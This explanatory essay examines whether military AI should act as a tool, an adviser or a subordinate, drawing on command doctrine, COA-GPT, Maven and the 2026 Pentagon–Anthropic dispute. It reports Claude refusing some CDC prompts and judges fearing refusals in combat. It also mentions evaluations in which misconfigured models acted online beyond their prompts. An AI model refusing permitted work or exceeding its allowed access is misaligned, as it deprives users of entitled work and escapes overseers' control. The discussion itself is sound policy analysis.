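# Keeping humans in the military command chain: AI as tool, adviser or subordinate

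## Command, control and the three places AI could take

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search drone footage for vehicles, to draft plans and, in some weapons, to pick out targets and strike them. Everyday use has also spread quickly, with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, reaching 1.5 million users in six months (Nichols, *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, 2026). Officers, lawyers and researchers disagree about what role this software should have under a commander. Some regard it as equipment, like a rifle sight or a radio. Others want it to be an adviser that makes proposals and leaves the decisions to the officer in charge. Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, wants it to be a subordinate that receives a mission from a human commander and works out how to carry it out.

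People already hold two of those positions, adviser and subordinate, in every army. It helps to understand how they work between people before asking whether software could fill them.

### Command and control as separate ideas

Military writers often use "command and control", or C2, as a single phrase. *Reimagining Command and Control* (2024), by the American think tank SCSP, treats it as one act, the "exercise of authority and direction by a commander over assigned forces". The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024), which replaced a manual titled *Command and Control*, gives command and control each their own theory chapter.

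In the Australian definition, command is the lawful authority that a commander holds over subordinates through rank or appointment. It belongs to an individual, never to a group or institution, and has five elements. Three are things a commander has: responsibility, the duty to do the job to an accepted standard; authority, the right and power to give orders; and accountability, the obligation to answer for the outcome. The other two, making decisions and leading, are things a commander does. The first three depend on one another. Nobody can fairly be responsible for a result without the power to bring it about, and the Australians doubt that responsibility can exist without authority and accountability. Commanders are accountable for what happens under their command even if they did not know of it and were not at fault.

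Control is narrower than command. It means directing and monitoring how units carry out orders, and it depends on direction, feedback, information and communication. Much of it can be calculated (fuel, distances, rates of movement, the effects of weapons), which is why the Australian manual calls it more of a science than an art. A typical control measure is a boundary drawn on a map, which keeps neighbouring units out of each other's way without further explanation.

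The manual illustrates this with the Battle of Britain in 1940. German radar was more capable, but the Royal Air Force's Fighter Command was better organised to use what radar found. Radar reports went to a filter room, where staff resolved contradictions between them. Operations staff added sightings from ground observers and the positions of friendly aircraft, and sector controllers then guided the pilots towards the incoming bombers. Nearly all of this was control, and a computer could now do much of it. Command lay with Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, who was responsible and accountable for the whole system and would have remained so even if the filter room had worked faster.

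Under the Australian manual, software cannot hold command, because command depends on "actions only human beings can perform, despite the advance of technology". One reason given is that machines that cannot make intuitive and creative judgements should not replace people who can. That reason holds only while machines lack these abilities, and the manual dates from January 2024. Its other reasons are stronger because they do not depend on how capable the software is. Enemies can attack or disrupt the networks that software runs on, and the authority to command comes from law. In Australia, the Defence Act 1903 gives that authority to the Chief of the Defence Force, who assigns it to other commanders.

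### Who may act for whom

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals through which authority, direction, and control is exercised" for a lawful objective. Australia similarly defines it as a succession of commanders, from superior to subordinate, each of whom takes orders from above and issues them below. Both definitions describe a chain of people. The American memorandum does not expressly bar an AI system from occupying a link, but the word "individuals" is hard to reconcile with putting one there. The memorandum also orders a new edition of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that the memorandum places accountability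 for AI use within the military chain instead of with outside regulators.

Commanders rarely do everything themselves, so they let subordinates or staff officers decide and act in their name within a set area. Under the Australian manual, the commander still remains accountable for the mission, the lives of subordinates and the use of resources, which is a reason to think hard about how much to delegate. In 2017 an American raid on al-Qaeda in Yemen led to the death of a US serviceman, the loss of an aircraft and civilian casualties. General Joseph Votel, the head of US Central Command, told a Senate committee that he was responsible for the mission and accepted responsibility for the civilian casualties, although generals at his level do not lead raids in person.

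When a superior delegates authority to another person, both must answer for it. The subordinate answers for how they used the authority, and the superior answers for having given it and for the results. Nichols, though he favours AI subordinates, concedes that this fails when the subordinate is software. An AI agent can take on tasks but not accountability, so the commander who fielded it must also answer for how it used the authority.

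Commanders also have a staff. According to the Australian manual, a competent commander could do much of a headquarters' work alone, but "very slowly". Staff officers collect and analyse information, recommend courses of action, turn decisions into plans and orders, and monitor the operation. The US Army's standard routine for this work is the military decision-making process, which Matei and Reed (2025) describe in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*. The headquarters receives a mission from above. The staff analyse it, pick out what matters, and develop and compare several courses of action. The process ends in orders that contain only the essential tasks.

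Staff officers get their authority from the commander they serve. Under the Australian manual, they should be candid, bring bad news and unpopular options, and then carry out the commander's decision even when it goes against their advice. Trusted staff also make routine decisions on the commander's behalf, which frees the commander to focus on the most important ones. An AI in a staff role could likewise move from giving advice to making routine decisions without any formal change in its role.

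### Mission command

The Australian manual describes a spectrum of how much commanders delegate. Prescriptive command is at one end, with detailed orders, strict compliance and decisions made at the top. It suits operations in which a miscalculation could be calamitous, but it works badly when events move faster than orders. Mission command is at the other end, where the superior states the purpose and limits and the subordinate chooses the method.

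The Prussian army developed this way of commanding under the name *Auftragstaktik*, after studying Napoleon's victories at Austerlitz and Jena. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* also attributes it to technology, as distances and speeds grew in the nineteenth century until nobody could direct a whole battle from the centre. Most Western armies now say they follow mission command, though they practise it unevenly.

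Mission command rests on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants. Australian doctrine adds a brief description of the method. Commanders should write the intent themselves, keep it to a few paragraphs at most, and if possible deliver it face to face so that subordinates can ask about anything unclear. Intent is most useful when the plan stops working. A lieutenant who knows that the company wants a bridge in order to cross the river can give up on the bridge and find a ford. Under the Australian manual, subordinates must act when their orders no longer fit the situation, and missing an opportunity deserves harsher censure than an honest error of judgement.

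In return, the commander chiefly owes subordinates support when they make mistakes in good faith. John Boyd, the American air force colonel and strategist, compared the arrangement to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to leave wide freedom over the means. The manual warns against treating mission command as "set and forget". Subordinates explain their understanding of the task back to the commander, a practice called the backbrief, and the commander keeps checking.

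NATO's official formula is centralised intent and decentralised execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* contains a good objection to a narrow reading of this. If subordinates are given only the execution, mission command is an empty idea, because even the rigid Russian system leaves execution to the people at the front. Subordinates must also make some of the decisions. The same test is useful for machines. A drone that flies a route someone else planned and bombs a target someone else marked is only executing.

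Real commanders mix the two styles. In 1918 Lieutenant General John Monash planned the attack on the French village of Hamel with his Australian subordinates. Monash wanted to open with tanks, but his subordinates preferred to lead with infantry advancing behind moving artillery fire. He accepted their plan because he thought either could work and they would fight better for their own. Once the battle began, he didn't let anyone depart from the plan. The attackers took the village and the ground around it in 93 minutes.

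### The vocabulary of the loop

Much of the public argument about military AI instead uses the language of the human and the loop. The loop is the repeating cycle in which a force observes, interprets what it has observed, decides and acts.

A human is *in the loop* when the system needs a person's approval before it can take some step, usually the use of force. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when the system acts and nobody can intervene. These terms are often used loosely. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) describes success with AI as gradually pushing people "out of the loop", first into supervision and then into the job of a "killswitch operator", but under the definitions above, people in both roles are still on the loop.

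A *decision-support system* is software that informs or recommends military decisions but does not itself apply force. One example is the US Army's Maven Smart System, which detects objects in satellite imagery and helps staff rank possible targets.

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This wording follows the Pentagon's 2023 directive. States have not agreed on a definition, but *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes the Pentagon's as the most commonly cited.

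*Meaningful human control* is the demand that people understand a weapon well enough, and have enough power to intervene, to govern its use of force. Definitions also differ, but Ekelhof (2019) and Eklund (2020), whose work Hepworth and colleagues summarise, propose four conditions that existing definitions share: operators with proper training and clear information, the means and time to intervene, predictable and well-tested behaviour, and a framework of accountability for the system's whole life. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now prefers "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

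"In the loop" means that a person acts at a certain step in a process. The term indicates very little about who set the goal, who may refuse, or who holds authority over whom. An operator who approves two hundred strikes in a shift is in the loop for each one, but may have decided rather little, because software chose and ranked every target. A colonel who gave a drone its mission at dawn and then lost contact with it is out of the loop, despite having decided what the drone was for.

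Several critics of the loop have noticed that a human presence at the final step can mean little if the important choices came earlier. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), a defence news site, objects to halting an automated process at a crucial point for human input, because the pause slows the machine and leaves the person only a narrow set of options. It proposes that designers build the commander's intent into the software beforehand. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, is far warier of military AI and would disagree with the article about almost any actual weapon, but its *The Autonomous Conductor?* warns of a human who stays "nominally in charge" while decision-support tools shape which options come into view.

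Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that as systems become more autonomous, people turn from decision-makers into supervisors, and their authority shifts to the earlier stages of designing the system and authorising its use. They still want mandatory human checkpoints at points where a conflict might escalate. That seems right, since checkpoints are a useful safeguard, but they don't settle whether the AI should be a tool, an adviser or a subordinate.

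A system's place in one vocabulary doesn't determine its place in the other, as air defence shows. Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, class AI-enhanced missile defence as a tool because people have given it a narrow remit and a well-specified goal. If a ship's captain switches on such a system and lets it fire at incoming missiles by itself, the captain is on the loop at best, but the system is still a tool. An AI with a broad mission of its own would be a subordinate, yet it might have to ask permission before every shot, which would put a human in the loop.

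### A drone over a valley

Suppose a company of soldiers holds a village, and rockets fired from a nearby valley keep hitting it. A drone flying over the valley films a truck carrying what may be launch tubes.

If the AI is a tool, a soldier watching the video uses it to sharpen the picture, then decides whether the object is a rocket launcher and whether to report it. The software, like the camera, has no position in the company.

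If the AI is an adviser, it identifies the truck as a launcher, gives a confidence level and recommends a strike before the crew can drive away. The company commander can accept the recommendation, reject it or ask for alternatives, and any order to fire comes from the commander.

When the AI is a subordinate, the commander gives it a mission before anyone has seen a truck. The mission is to stop launches from the valley, within limits such as no strikes near the school and no more than two drones at once. The AI then chooses how to do this. It might strike the launcher, block the only road to the firing position, or leave the truck alone for an hour and follow it to where the crew keeps its rockets. The commander has made no decision about this particular truck. The commander can also require the AI to ask before it fires. It would still be a subordinate, because it would still be choosing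 how to pursue the mission.

The camera image is the same in all three cases, but the human decides something different in each: what the image shows, whether to strike, or what the whole effort is for.

Writers on military AI use the words tool, adviser and subordinate, but do not usually treat them as a set. Probasco and Jang come closest with tool, coach and enforcer, which they distinguish by how much discretion the AI has over goals and how free people are to ignore it. In their example, an alarm clock that rings is a tool, while one that recommended a job with a later start would be more like a coach. Their example of an enforcer is a drone that could threaten to shoot soldiers who were massacring civilians. The enforcer differs from a subordinate because it has power over the troops rather than serving under a commander.

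Other schemes rank AI by its level of autonomy. Annett and Giordano describe five levels, from assistive and advisory AI up to systems that direct themselves in complex surroundings. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, sorts AI in targeting into decision support, recommendation, and recommendation with execution. Such schemes measure how much the machine does, but they are less helpful in determining what it is entitled to do, since a machine can move up several levels without anyone having given it a mission.

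The terms "tool", "adviser" and "subordinate" are each common. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) describes AI as an adviser, with agents inside the staff continually producing a "menu of options for the commander". Matei and Reed call AI-enabled command software a digital extension of the staff. Nichols distinguishes tools, which people use, from subordinates, whom they command.

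All three models are ideal types, simplified to help classify real systems, and a single system can shift between them within minutes. Matei and Reed open with a scene near Bakhmut in which a Ukrainian intelligence captain works with DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system. The software has served as a tool by sifting terabytes of drone footage and tagging thousands of possible targets. It then acts as an adviser, suggesting that a halted armoured column may mark an artillery staging point. The captain requests a strike through the same system.

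Official labels do not always settle what role something has either. Nichols points out that the US Army classes its mine-detector dogs as a specialised detection tool but still assigns the dog teams missions and tracks their readiness.

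## AI as a tool used at human discretion

The tool model treats AI as equipment, with no role or authority of its own. In its strict form, a person must start each use, and the software's output has no standing until a person adopts it. If the software draws a box around a truck on a screen, for example, the truck is not a target until a person decides it is. The user must also be able to do the work without the software, even if it takes longer.

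A soldier who uses AI to sharpen a drone's picture meets all three easily. Official assurances can be weaker. When the US military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran, it said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That would also be true if the AI were an adviser. A tool differs from an adviser because it does nothing until someone chooses to use it, and because the unit could manage without it.

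### Why people must answer for force

The main argument for the tool model is that using force requires someone who can hold authority and answer for how they use it, and only people can do both. On this view, AI can be no more than an instrument that such a person uses.

Only people can hold authority partly because of current law, which legislators could change. Making software answerable for its failures would be harder. Commanders can pull a failed AI agent from the mission, but as Nichols puts it, the agent has "no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind to hold". Legislators could make software a legal person, as they have done with companies, but courts punish a company through its money and its managers, and software has neither unless a person supplies them.

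The principle that a person must answer for the use of force is widely accepted. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations assessment of the June 2026 memorandum that experts from both American parties have called for human accountability in military AI for years.

If force requires an answerable person, someone with authority must answer for every strike, but it doesn't follow that this person must choose every strike. Nichols accepts that only people can answer for force and still wants AI subordinates. An argument from answerability to the tool model also needs the premise that people can fairly answer only for uses of force that they chose or could foresee.

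Armies do not hold human commanders to such a narrow standard, as the 2017 raid in Yemen showed. But software cannot share the blame as a human subordinate does. That makes the extra premise more plausible for machines than for human subordinates, which is probably the best reason to prefer using AI as a tool.

### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) argues from economics rather than law. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), defines data as what the decision-maker has observed and prediction as filling in missing information, whether about the future or about what a blurred shape is. Judgement is deciding what each possible outcome is worth, and action is carrying out the choice.

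In the example of the truck in the valley, the drone's video is the data, and the software's prediction might be an 80 per cent chance that the truck is a rocket launcher. The commander must then weigh the harm of destroying an innocent truck, *F*, against the harm of letting a launcher escape, *M*. If *p* is the probability that the truck is a launcher, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F* from striking and *pM* from holding fire. Striking is the better choice only if *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

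Suppose an AI tool predicts an 80 per cent chance that a target is a rocket launcher and not a farmer. If the commander thinks killing a farmer is nine times as bad as missing a launcher, the threshold for striking is 90 per cent, and the right action is to hold fire. Then a report arrives that the next rockets will be aimed at a crowded clinic. Missing the launcher now looks much worse, so killing a farmer is only three times as bad. The threshold falls to 75 per cent and the commander strikes, although the prediction has not changed.

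Real commanders don't work from a formula, and the law of war forbids some strikes whatever the result of the calculation. Still, better software would move the 80 per cent closer to 0 or 100 but would not supply the nine or the three. Near certainty would make that ratio matter less, but the commander would still have to decide whether destroying one launcher is worth more than following it to where the crew keeps its rockets.

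Goldfarb and Lindsay argue on economic grounds that machine prediction makes human judgement more valuable. When something becomes cheaper, demand rises for whatever people use with it. For example, people buy more butter when the price of bread falls. Similarly, analysts who once found five suspicious trucks a day may now have software that finds two hundred, and somebody has to decide how much each one matters.

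There is an important exception. If people can say in advance exactly when an action is right, one act of judgement can cover thousands of cases and the machine can do the rest. This also tempts organisations to move decisions to the top, since a senior officer can fix the rule once for everyone. Where cases differ too much for a rule, each prediction needs a fresh judgement, and decisions move down to junior people. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks accordingly:

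| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgement easy to define** | Automation has the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Judgement difficult** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

The argument supports the tool model only for some military tasks. It favours full automation for ordering spare parts, but keeps people in charge of fighting because war is likely to offer poor data and require hard judgements. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) adds that wars are rare and unpredictable, so AI has fewer chances to train for them than for commercial tasks. A clever enemy will also try to change any problem that software becomes good at solving.

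Part of this argument is now out of date. In 2020 Goldfarb and Lindsay could describe nearly every impressive achievement of AI as a triumph of prediction, but AI agents now also choose and carry out the steps of long tasks. A model might even learn to predict a particular commander's judgement. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, still maintains that AI "cannot be relied on for judgment", but this is a claim about ability and could become false. The claim that a machine is not entitled to decide what a farmer's life is worth does not depend on ability, but it comes from the argument about authority, not from economics.

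### A planning tool that the staff might come to need

Planning involves plentiful data and difficult judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Vincenzo Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, argues for using AI as an enabling tool in planning. He examines COA-GPT, an experimental system from the US Army's research laboratory that drafts courses of action (COAs). Staff give it the mission, the commander's guidance, text and images. A language model prompted with military doctrine then writes the drafts, and the staff can ask for changes. Once they approve a course of action, the system simulates it and scores the result.

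COA-GPT mainly saves time. A staff normally takes hours or days to develop courses of action and has time for two or three. COA-GPT produces them in seconds and can offer dozens. Gallitelli also expects more consistent quality when planners are tired or inexperienced.

Gallitelli's first doubt is about the system's scoring, which awards 10 points for destroying an enemy unit or taking key ground and subtracts 10 for losing or withdrawing a friendly unit. He compares this with Vietnam, where the Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated their counts, and the totals revealed little about the enemy's will to fight. Only 2 per cent of American commanders in a later survey thought the body count was a good measure. A planning system that rewards kills might similarly score a bloody attack higher than a manoeuvre that makes the enemy's position useless.

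The designers made what Goldfarb and Lindsay call a judgement when they decided in advance to deduct 10 points for each lost unit. A commander who picks the highest-scoring plan adopts that judgement, perhaps without noticing.

Gallitelli also worries about overfitting and the black box problem in machine learning. An overfitted model matches its training examples so closely that it fails on new ones. For example, a model trained on three products that each cost one dollar per 100 grams may fit a complicated curve through the three points instead of finding the simple rule, and then misprice a fourth product. The black box problem is that the software produces an answer without showing how it got there. COA-GPT also could not change the single order it gave each unit at the start of a simulated battle, and it lost more friendly units than methods that kept updating their commands.

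Engineers can fix much of this, and language models have improved greatly since the system appeared in 2024. Gallitelli proposes a successor that would attach probabilities to its plans and revise them during the fight. His more lasting recommendation is that doctrine should describe AI as a tool for generating, refining and testing plans, and never as the decision-maker. Commanders should have an explicit duty to question its output and the right to reject it, because they remain responsible.

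Although his doctrine treats AI as a tool, he also calls it an "advisory component" and wants teams in which AI agents are "effective active members". A more serious problem for the tool model is his hope that AI will shrink headquarters so that they can move and hide. He reports that units with Maven matched the targeting performance of the 2003 Iraq war with 20 soldiers instead of 2,000. If an army keeps only the 20, each of them can still reject a particular output, but the headquarters can no longer choose to do without the software.

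### Landmines, dogs and software that picks its own steps

A landmine fits the three conditions badly, although everyone would call it equipment. A soldier starts its use by burying it, but the victim sets it off, perhaps years later, and nobody approves the explosion.

Automation is possible because people can make judgements in advance. Approving a machine's actions this way seems good enough when the person can foresee what the machine will do and can call it off. A ship's missile defence meets both conditions, because the captain knows roughly what it will shoot at and can switch it off when the danger has passed. One could argue that an ordinary landmine is also a tool, since the soldier who laid it approved the explosion in advance, but it meets neither condition. The soldier in effect approved a rule that anyone who treads on that spot should be hit. The rule may be sensible on the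 morning of an attack, but it is wrong once farmers return to the field, and the mine cannot detect the change.

The mine-detection dog fits the tool model better, although it is much less like a machine. A handler starts the search and, when the dog signals, decides whether to mark the spot. Engineers can also clear the ground without a dog, only more slowly. The dog chooses where to sniff, and nobody can explain exactly how it identifies a scent, but neither fact gives it any authority.

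Nichols thinks the missions and readiness reports suggest that "tool" is an incomplete description of the dog. This argument seems weak, because the Army gives the mission to the dog and handler as a team. It also gives missions to tank crews and tracks whether their tanks work, and nobody concludes from this that the tank is a subordinate.

Software that chooses its own steps is harder to classify. Claude, the AI model of the American company Anthropic, can carry out tasks "without requiring ongoing user direction" once it has access to other software, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Suppose an intelligence officer asks such an agent to find out who owns a warehouse. It may take two hundred steps that nobody ordered as it searches archives, but it is still a tool if all it produces is a report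 that the officer can discard.

If the same agent can send messages or enter other computer systems, its steps can have consequences before anyone has read its output. Nichols cites three evaluations at Anthropic that caused real-world incidents because a misconfiguration had given the models internet access, contrary to their prompts. People had started all three tests, but nobody had approved what the models did outside them. The tool model therefore depends less on how many choices the software makes than on whether a person adopts those choices before they take effect.

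People still call such agents tools, often because they are talking about blame. An officer who insists that the AI is "just a tool" may be stating a rule that the user must answer for what happens, whatever the software did, rather than describing the software. Nichols objects to the word "use" but wants the same rule, so that no human can escape responsibility by blaming an agent.

The rule may well be right, but it can't make a system a tool in the descriptive sense. A soldier who could neither foresee nor stop an agent's actions did not have the discretion that the word "tool" implies. Blaming that soldier anyway would only hide a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

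### Whose discretion: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic supplies its AI model on terms that limit what customers may do with it. In 2026 this led to a fight with the Pentagon over whether an AI company should have a say in how the military uses its product, when a rifle manufacturer has no say in whom the army shoots.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to accept, or he would label it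 a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products. The Pentagon ordered them out of its systems within 180 days.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave mainly technical reasons for limiting Claude's use. He said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that mistakes would be grave. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said the limits were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

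The Pentagon objected to a private company restricting the armed forces beyond what the law requires. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. MeriTalk quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying more broadly that "operational control" belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

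Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the fear of remote interference baseless. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, the company cannot access, change or shut down the model, or see what the Pentagon types into it. Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract. The government did not dispute this evidence and conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black box model.

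But a supplier can also limit a model before delivery by training it to refuse certain requests, which an ordinary tool cannot do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, America's public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nobody suggested malice. The judges who later sided with the Pentagon worried about refusals in combat, citing the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

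That is a serious worry, and Judge Lin's finding about remote access does not resolve it. Testing reduces it in part, because the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each Claude model before approving it for operations. The worry also applies to other companies' models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, and one could say that of every large language model the Pentagon might buy instead.

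The courts have split because the Pentagon applied the label under two different laws. On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin struck down one designation, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, though she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job.

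On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Meanwhile, the designation still in force keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

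### No switch for the vendor

In June 2026, while the lawsuits were under way, the White House memorandum NSPM-11 made the Pentagon's position general policy. It requires national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. It also bars anyone from materially modifying such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

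This makes sense as a safeguard for the tool model, because a commander cannot have discretion over equipment that somebody else can turn off. The danger is greatest when the AI runs on the supplier's servers, where the supplier could withdraw the service and an enemy could have the same effect by cutting the connection.

According to Judge Lin, however, Anthropic had no such switch. Its contract contained two prohibitions, and the clause does not make clear whether a contractual prohibition counts as a capability to "prevent use". A separate provision goes further by directing agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The Council on Foreign Relations takes this to cover companies that repeatedly limit government use. The memorandum does not expressly mention refusals that come from training, but it requires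 systems to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape their internal behaviour to pursue given objectives.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), writes in the council's assessment that the dispute raised the questions of who controls a system after delivery and what the government may lawfully do with it. The clause gives control after delivery to the government. Nguyen thinks it remains unsettled whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits on lawful use, and would choose Congress.

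The memorandum also lets agencies keep working with a company they would otherwise have to drop, for up to a year, if national security requires it. When the memorandum appeared, the NSA was already using Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model, and Breaking Defense pointed out that the waiver could cover it.

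## AI as an adviser to the commander

Once a headquarters runs AI all day and has shrunk because of it, the adjunct model describes it better than the tool model does. Under the adjunct model, AI has a standing role in the staff. It receives information continuously, and officers expect to hear from it. It may give warnings or propose options that nobody requested. Its advice is not binding, so the commander can ignore it without permission or penalty, and nothing happens until a person gives an order.

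An article on The Cove describes a hypothetical adviser of this kind for the commander of a battlegroup, a force of about 600 to 1,200 soldiers. It is called Niner+, after "Niner", the radio callsign Western armies commonly give these commanders. The software trains alongside one officer for years and builds a record of how that officer thinks. If the officer tends to send tanks further than the supply trucks can follow, Niner+ warns in time to slow the advance. It also watches for signs that the officer is too tired to think clearly. The officer still makes every decision and is responsible for it.

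### AI at each step of planning

The staff begin by working out what the higher headquarters wants, what forces they have and what the enemy is doing. Much of this work is reading, and software now does a lot of it. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, cites officials who say the Maven Smart System handles about six million pages of text a day. A language model can also check a commander's draft intent against the higher headquarters' order, as Niner+ does. Students at the US Army's Command and General Staff School experiment with AI tools on unclassified material, according to DVIDS, the American military's media service.

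Next the staff develop courses of action, which language models such as the US Army's COA-GPT can draft for them.

Officers traditionally compare the drafts by talking through each plan move by move while somebody plays the enemy. AI agents can play the enemy instead and vary the assumptions each time, as Benjamin Jensen, a strategy scholar and army reserve officer, suggests in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures*. Simulations can also run a plan many times to estimate how often it works. However, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that, in experiments with American theatre staff officers, language models were unreliable at calculating, reasoning about geography and remembering long exchanges. This objection is quickly becoming outdated, because newer models calculate far better and developers can leave the sums to ordinary software.

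Finally, the staff write the orders. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, expects language models to help with these long documents but doubts that any commander will let a machine issue them. Technically, though, issuing an order is a small step from drafting it. COA-GPT wrote each plan as a short description plus a command for every unit, in a format that a game engine could carry out directly. In an army with many drones, the file that a commander reads as a draft could also go straight to the drones, so the AI remains an adviser only because a person must release the order first.

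### How Maven proposes a target

Maven belongs to the American government, but the software company Palantir develops it. It brings intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps together in one display. Image-recognition models search the pictures for objects such as vehicles and mark possible matches on the map. An analyst opens a mark, compares it with other evidence, and either dismisses it or nominates it as a target. The software then helps staff rank the nominations and match them with weapons. An officer with the authority to strike approves or refuses. Each headquarters has its own procedures and rules of engagement, so the length of the review may vary even when the display is the same.

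Maven does something that the tool model rules out, because it shows people possible targets they did not ask about. In the example of the truck in the valley, a soldier with a tool starts with a question about a particular picture, whereas an analyst with Maven starts with a map that is already marked and has to decide which marks deserve a closer look.

Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly. In 2024 the Pentagon signed a contract to extend it to thousands of users at five of its major commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the campaign against Iran raised demand, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In March Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make Maven a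 formal programme of record by the end of the fiscal year. Since 1 October every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, has had access. Previously only certain units did, and only through a secret network. The Coast Guard also wants the system, according to *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

Maven is also used for much more than targeting. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, and Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that it is also used for logistics, readiness and budgeting. The Marines now file their situation reports through a Maven application instead of by hand. This is convenient, but it creates a problem for the adjunct model, because a commander who doubts the software's advice would normally check it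 against reports from the units, which now arrive through the same software.

Outsiders may find it harder to follow what the Pentagon's AI office does next. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office was rebranded as the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's orders, and that experts want it to publish more, as its predecessor did.

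### Machine plans against human plans

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested their planner, which used the now long outdated language model GPT-4 Turbo, in a modified version of the strategy video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units, mostly tanks, had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. For each version of the system, they generated five plans and ran each one ten times, for a total of 50 battles per version.

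Some versions also received human comments. One was to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation, and another was to leave one bridge to the scouts and divide the other ground forces between the enemy's two artillery units. With the comments, average scores rose and results varied less. The best version scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert, who played the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard. Unlike COA-GPT, the expert could change orders throughout the battle.

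Goecks and Waytowich gave the same two comments on every plan, so their trial shows that the system could follow good suggestions, but not whether a tired commander would have noticed what a plan lacked. The enemy was also easy to plan against, because its ground units moved to fixed defensive positions and opened fire when someone came within range.

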